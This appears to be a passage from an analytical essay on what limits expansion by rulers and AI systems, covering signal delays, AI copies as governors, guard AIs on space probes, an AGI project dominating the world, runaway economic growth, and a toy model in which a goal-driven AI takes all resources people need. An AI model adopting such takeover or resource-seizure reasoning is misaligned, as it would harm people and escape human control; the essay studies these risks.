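Delay hurts a ruler because the province changes before an order arrives, and how much it changes depends on who lives there. Several commenters rightly replied that impatience needn't stop an AI, which could wait or switch itself off for a few milliseconds, but the province would still change in the meantime. A harvest takes a season however fast the governor thinks, so a ruler of farmers loses nothing by thinking faster. A colony of fast minds on Mars could do ten months of planning between sending a report and receiving the reply, though they would still need ordinary time to build weapons.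 Another commenter gave the example of electronic markets, where prices change too quickly for trading machines more than a few kilometres apart to communicate usefully.

Copies of one AI might need to exchange fewer messages than human officials do. A human governor writes home partly to find out what his government wants, but a copy of the ruler already knows what the ruler would decide given the same facts. Suppose a governor refers 100 decisions a year to the capital, 80 to learn what the government wants and 20 because the answer depends on events elsewhere. A copy would have to refer only those 20. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) doubts that a single AI is certain to take over, but accepts that internal delay would hinder one AI very little.

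Copying can't avoid the remaining 20 decisions. If two copies share one spare fleet, neither knows which of them needs it more until a message arrives. The copies would also learn different things. At 10,000 times human speed, a year apart is 10,000 years of separate thought, and nobody knows whether an AI's aims would stay the same for that long. A ruler could periodically reset each copy to the original, but this would erase some of what the copy had learned about its province.

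### Settlements around other stars

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) argues that distance would split any species that settled many stars into separate cultures. An "interstellar Napoleon" could not control colonies further away than light travels in a lifetime. That limit is partly specific to humans, since an AI need not die. The paper also argues that coordination fails when messages take much longer to arrive than a culture takes to change, and this reason applies to AI too. If fast minds also change their culture faster, they would reach this limit at a shorter distance.

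Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, expects that delays may make some local decision-making inevitable. A ruler could accept that, as London did with its governors, or decide not to found the colony. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that a strong world government might ban settlement beyond the distance it could manage, because independent colonies could ignore its rules on population or competition, and a single colony that expanded without restraint could undo the rules for everyone. Under the marginal rule, a colony that is likely to become a rival burdens the state long after its founding and may yield nothing.

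Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes a way to govern more distant settlements. Every probe would carry an AI able to overpower anyone in the colony the probe founded. Punishment from a distance would come too late, because settlers in neighbouring galaxies might take millions of years to learn of a conquest and respond. The AI would enforce a short list of rules, such as respect for other settlements' property, and stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the AI on board. The colonists would otherwise govern themselves.

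A ruler with identical governors risks losing all his provinces at once. Using different designs for Forethought's guards is also dangerous, because one rogue colony might be able to destroy the others. If 1,000 colonies have guards of different designs, and each design has a 0.1% chance of a serious flaw, there is a 63% chance that at least one guard is flawed. If all the guards share a design, the chance falls to 0.1%, but a flaw would affect every colony. Forethought also worries about making bad rules permanent, and would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only the agreed rules.

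If the guards worked, distance would no longer limit the area under one set of laws, but it would still limit how much the centre could decide from day to day.

### Rivals with similar machines

Signal delays on Earth are so short that rivals with similar AI would probably stop an expanding power before the delays did, as the two empires in Findlay's model stop each other.

Two such rivals could avoid the losses of war by agreeing on a frontier. Suppose they dispute a territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would suffer losses worth 20 in the fighting. Each expects a net gain of 30 from war, but an even split would give each of them 50.

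A commenter in the discussion of *A Brief Chat on World Government* expects rival AIs to merge into one AI with a combined goal. Each would prefer to trick the other if it could, so they would spend a fraction of a percent of their resources on checking each other. A merger would avoid a war, but it would also remove the rival that had limited each side's expansion. Smaller countries that had played the two powers off against each other would then face one larger power.

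A bargain is also harder to keep when one side is growing faster. Suppose that by next year the stronger side would win nine wars out of ten. The weaker side would then expect to lose 10 by fighting, and might have to accept almost any terms. Fighting now is worth 30 to it, so it has good reason to attack unless the stronger side can compensate it in advance or commit to the present split.

### The first AGI project as a world government

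Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how rivals might stop being a limit on expansion. The governing board of the first project to build AGI would, by default, decide what its AI systems obey. If these systems improved very quickly, the project could gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. It might automate nearly the whole economy, build its own army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from developing a similar AI. Nobody could force the project to share its power, though it could choose to.

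Such a project would need almost no extra resources to control each additional country. MacAskill and Hadshar call these possibilities speculative. The argument holds only if progress is fast, continues for long enough, and depends little on anyone outside the project.

Others would also have to fail to intervene in time. A company's own government could monitor it and take it over by force. Other countries could threaten a government project with war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, until it gave them access to the model. A consortium of governments would be harder to resist, because it would have more military power and could include the whole chip supply chain.

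Like the weaker side in the bargain, countries outside the project would have a reason to steal the model or attack before the project succeeded. Forethought therefore recommends offering them major benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. Making that promise credible may be the hardest part, since the project would later be strong enough to break it.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

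A country might become dominant without threatening anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) points out that if all economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes never change. But if AI and robots did all the work, a country could spend its output on more of them, which would produce more output. Growth might then keep accelerating. In Forethought's simplest model, output after t years is

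Y = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t),

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any time is k times current output, so larger economies grow faster.

Suppose the leader starts with an output of 60, all other countries trade as a single bloc with an output of 40, and k is 0.001. At first, the leader grows at 6% a year and the bloc at 4%.

| Years | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
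|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

By the last row, the leader could spend 0.2% of its output on defence and match rivals who spent 10% of theirs. The formula gives infinite output about two months later, so it can apply only until physical limits slow growth.

The leader needs to start with more than half of world output, or a bloc of all the other countries would outgrow it. The United States has about 25% at market prices. Forethought thinks AI could raise the American share to about 70%, by analogy with Britain's eightfold gain during the industrial revolution. A 25% share cannot grow eightfold, so the analogy works only if the ratio of American to foreign output does, rising from 1:3 to 8:3. The United States and its allies together already have more than half of world output.

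Most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly, as Forethought acknowledges. RAND, an American research organisation, estimates from a model that AI agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster between 2025 and 2045. That would be enormous by ordinary standards, but even if only the United States grew that much faster, its share of the world economy would rise from 25% to about 41% in twenty years, still less than half.

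No country makes everything it needs. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third, which leaves the leader's share unchanged and gives it a strong position in trade negotiations. This depends on every country losing the same proportion of its output. If the others' output fell from 40 to 13 and the leader's also fell to 13, perhaps because it could no longer get the machines that make its chips, its lead would be gone.

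Forethought finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to invent, and the leader's own companies would want to sell to them. For example, American AI might show German workers how to build robots in German factories, which would leave the robots in Germany. Preventing this would take a large, coordinated effort and reduce the leader's income. Forethought thinks a group that had seized power in a coup, or a bloc of democracies trying to outgrow authoritarian countries, might make that effort.

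A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects much less copying, because once AI systems do the research, no human employees will know the secrets and there will be nobody to bribe or recruit as a spy. The commenter thinks even a small country could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, as long as other countries didn't attack it or cut off its trade. A small country would find those conditions hard to secure.

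Members of a dominant bloc might also fear being left behind later themselves. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology or binding commitments might reassure them, and a single country wouldn't have this problem if its government could prevent a split.

A country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by expanding into space, because only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the solar system's energy, its rivals could copy all its technology and still never catch up. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, but Haqq-Misra notes that a state can withdraw from a treaty or ignore it. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that a weaker power could instead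 overtake the leader by being first to build a vast swarm of solar collectors around the Sun.

Forethought considers it unlikely but plausible that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. If a company had a monopoly on the best AI for nine months, and its $1 trillion of factories and robots doubled every month, it would end with $512 trillion of them, more than the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world. If they doubled once a year, which is Forethought's estimate for the period just after AGI, the company would end with only $1.7 trillion. Forethought later added that faster doubling is more plausible if AI software has first improved far beyond AGI.

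### When the stopping point is too far away

An agent without serious rivals could still stop expanding if further resources did little for its goal. But under the marginal rule, it stops only when gaining another unit would set back its goal as much as advance it. By then, it may have expanded far into territory that other people need.

Suppose an AI's only goal is to protect an archive that it values at 1 million. With R units of resources, it has a 1/R chance of losing the archive. One more unit is therefore worth about 1,000,000/R² to the AI. The world contains 3,000 units, of which people need 1,000 to live.

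| Cost of one more unit | Units the AI wants | Units left for people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.25 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0 |

Returns diminish steeply in all three rows. By the thousandth unit, one more reduces the risk by only one in a million. The AI leaves people enough in the first two rows because resources are hard to acquire, and takes everything in the third because they are easy to acquire. People's losses affect its decision only if its goal includes them or people can resist strongly enough to make resources harder to acquire.

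The northern Mongols lost their independence in much the same way, once it became cheaper for the Manchus to rule them.

A small addition to the goal can remove the limit. If the AI also values every unit at 0.02 for its own sake, however many it has, taking another is always worth giving up 0.01. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) agrees with Bostrom that nearly all goals benefit from more resources, but makes an exception for goals that require contact between settlements. These would gain much less from expansion far beyond a supercluster, a large group of galaxies.

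Bostrom argued that even an AI concerned only with its home planet would have reasons to expand. It could use distant resources to build better defences and to calculate how best to use what it had at home. If new resources kept getting easier to acquire, it could keep expanding indefinitely despite steeply diminishing returns.

Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, shows that such an AI would have to stop somewhere. The expansion of the universe eventually puts distant colonies out of contact, and a colony that can never send anything home is useless to a purely local goal. If the AI expands at a speed v, measured as a fraction of the speed of light, the furthest useful colony is at a distance of

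16.6 × v / (1 + v) billion light years.

At close to the speed of light, this distance is about 8.3 billion light years, more than 3,000 times as far as the Andromeda galaxy. The marginal rule would hold perfectly there but would not help anyone on Earth.

Some researchers doubt that advanced civilisations would want to expand so far. *Against the Empire* (Ćirković, 2008) argues that they are more likely to stay compact and make better use of what they have. *Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* reaches a similar conclusion, because resources spent on interstellar travel could go into faster and denser computers at home.

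*Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) argues that even if most civilisations chose to stay at home, the few that expanded would end up with nearly all the resources. The same reasoning applies to AI systems on Earth, but only if the majority let the others expand. Hanson thinks a government might be able to stop every unauthorised probe, and it could hold back an expansionist minority for as long as it did so.
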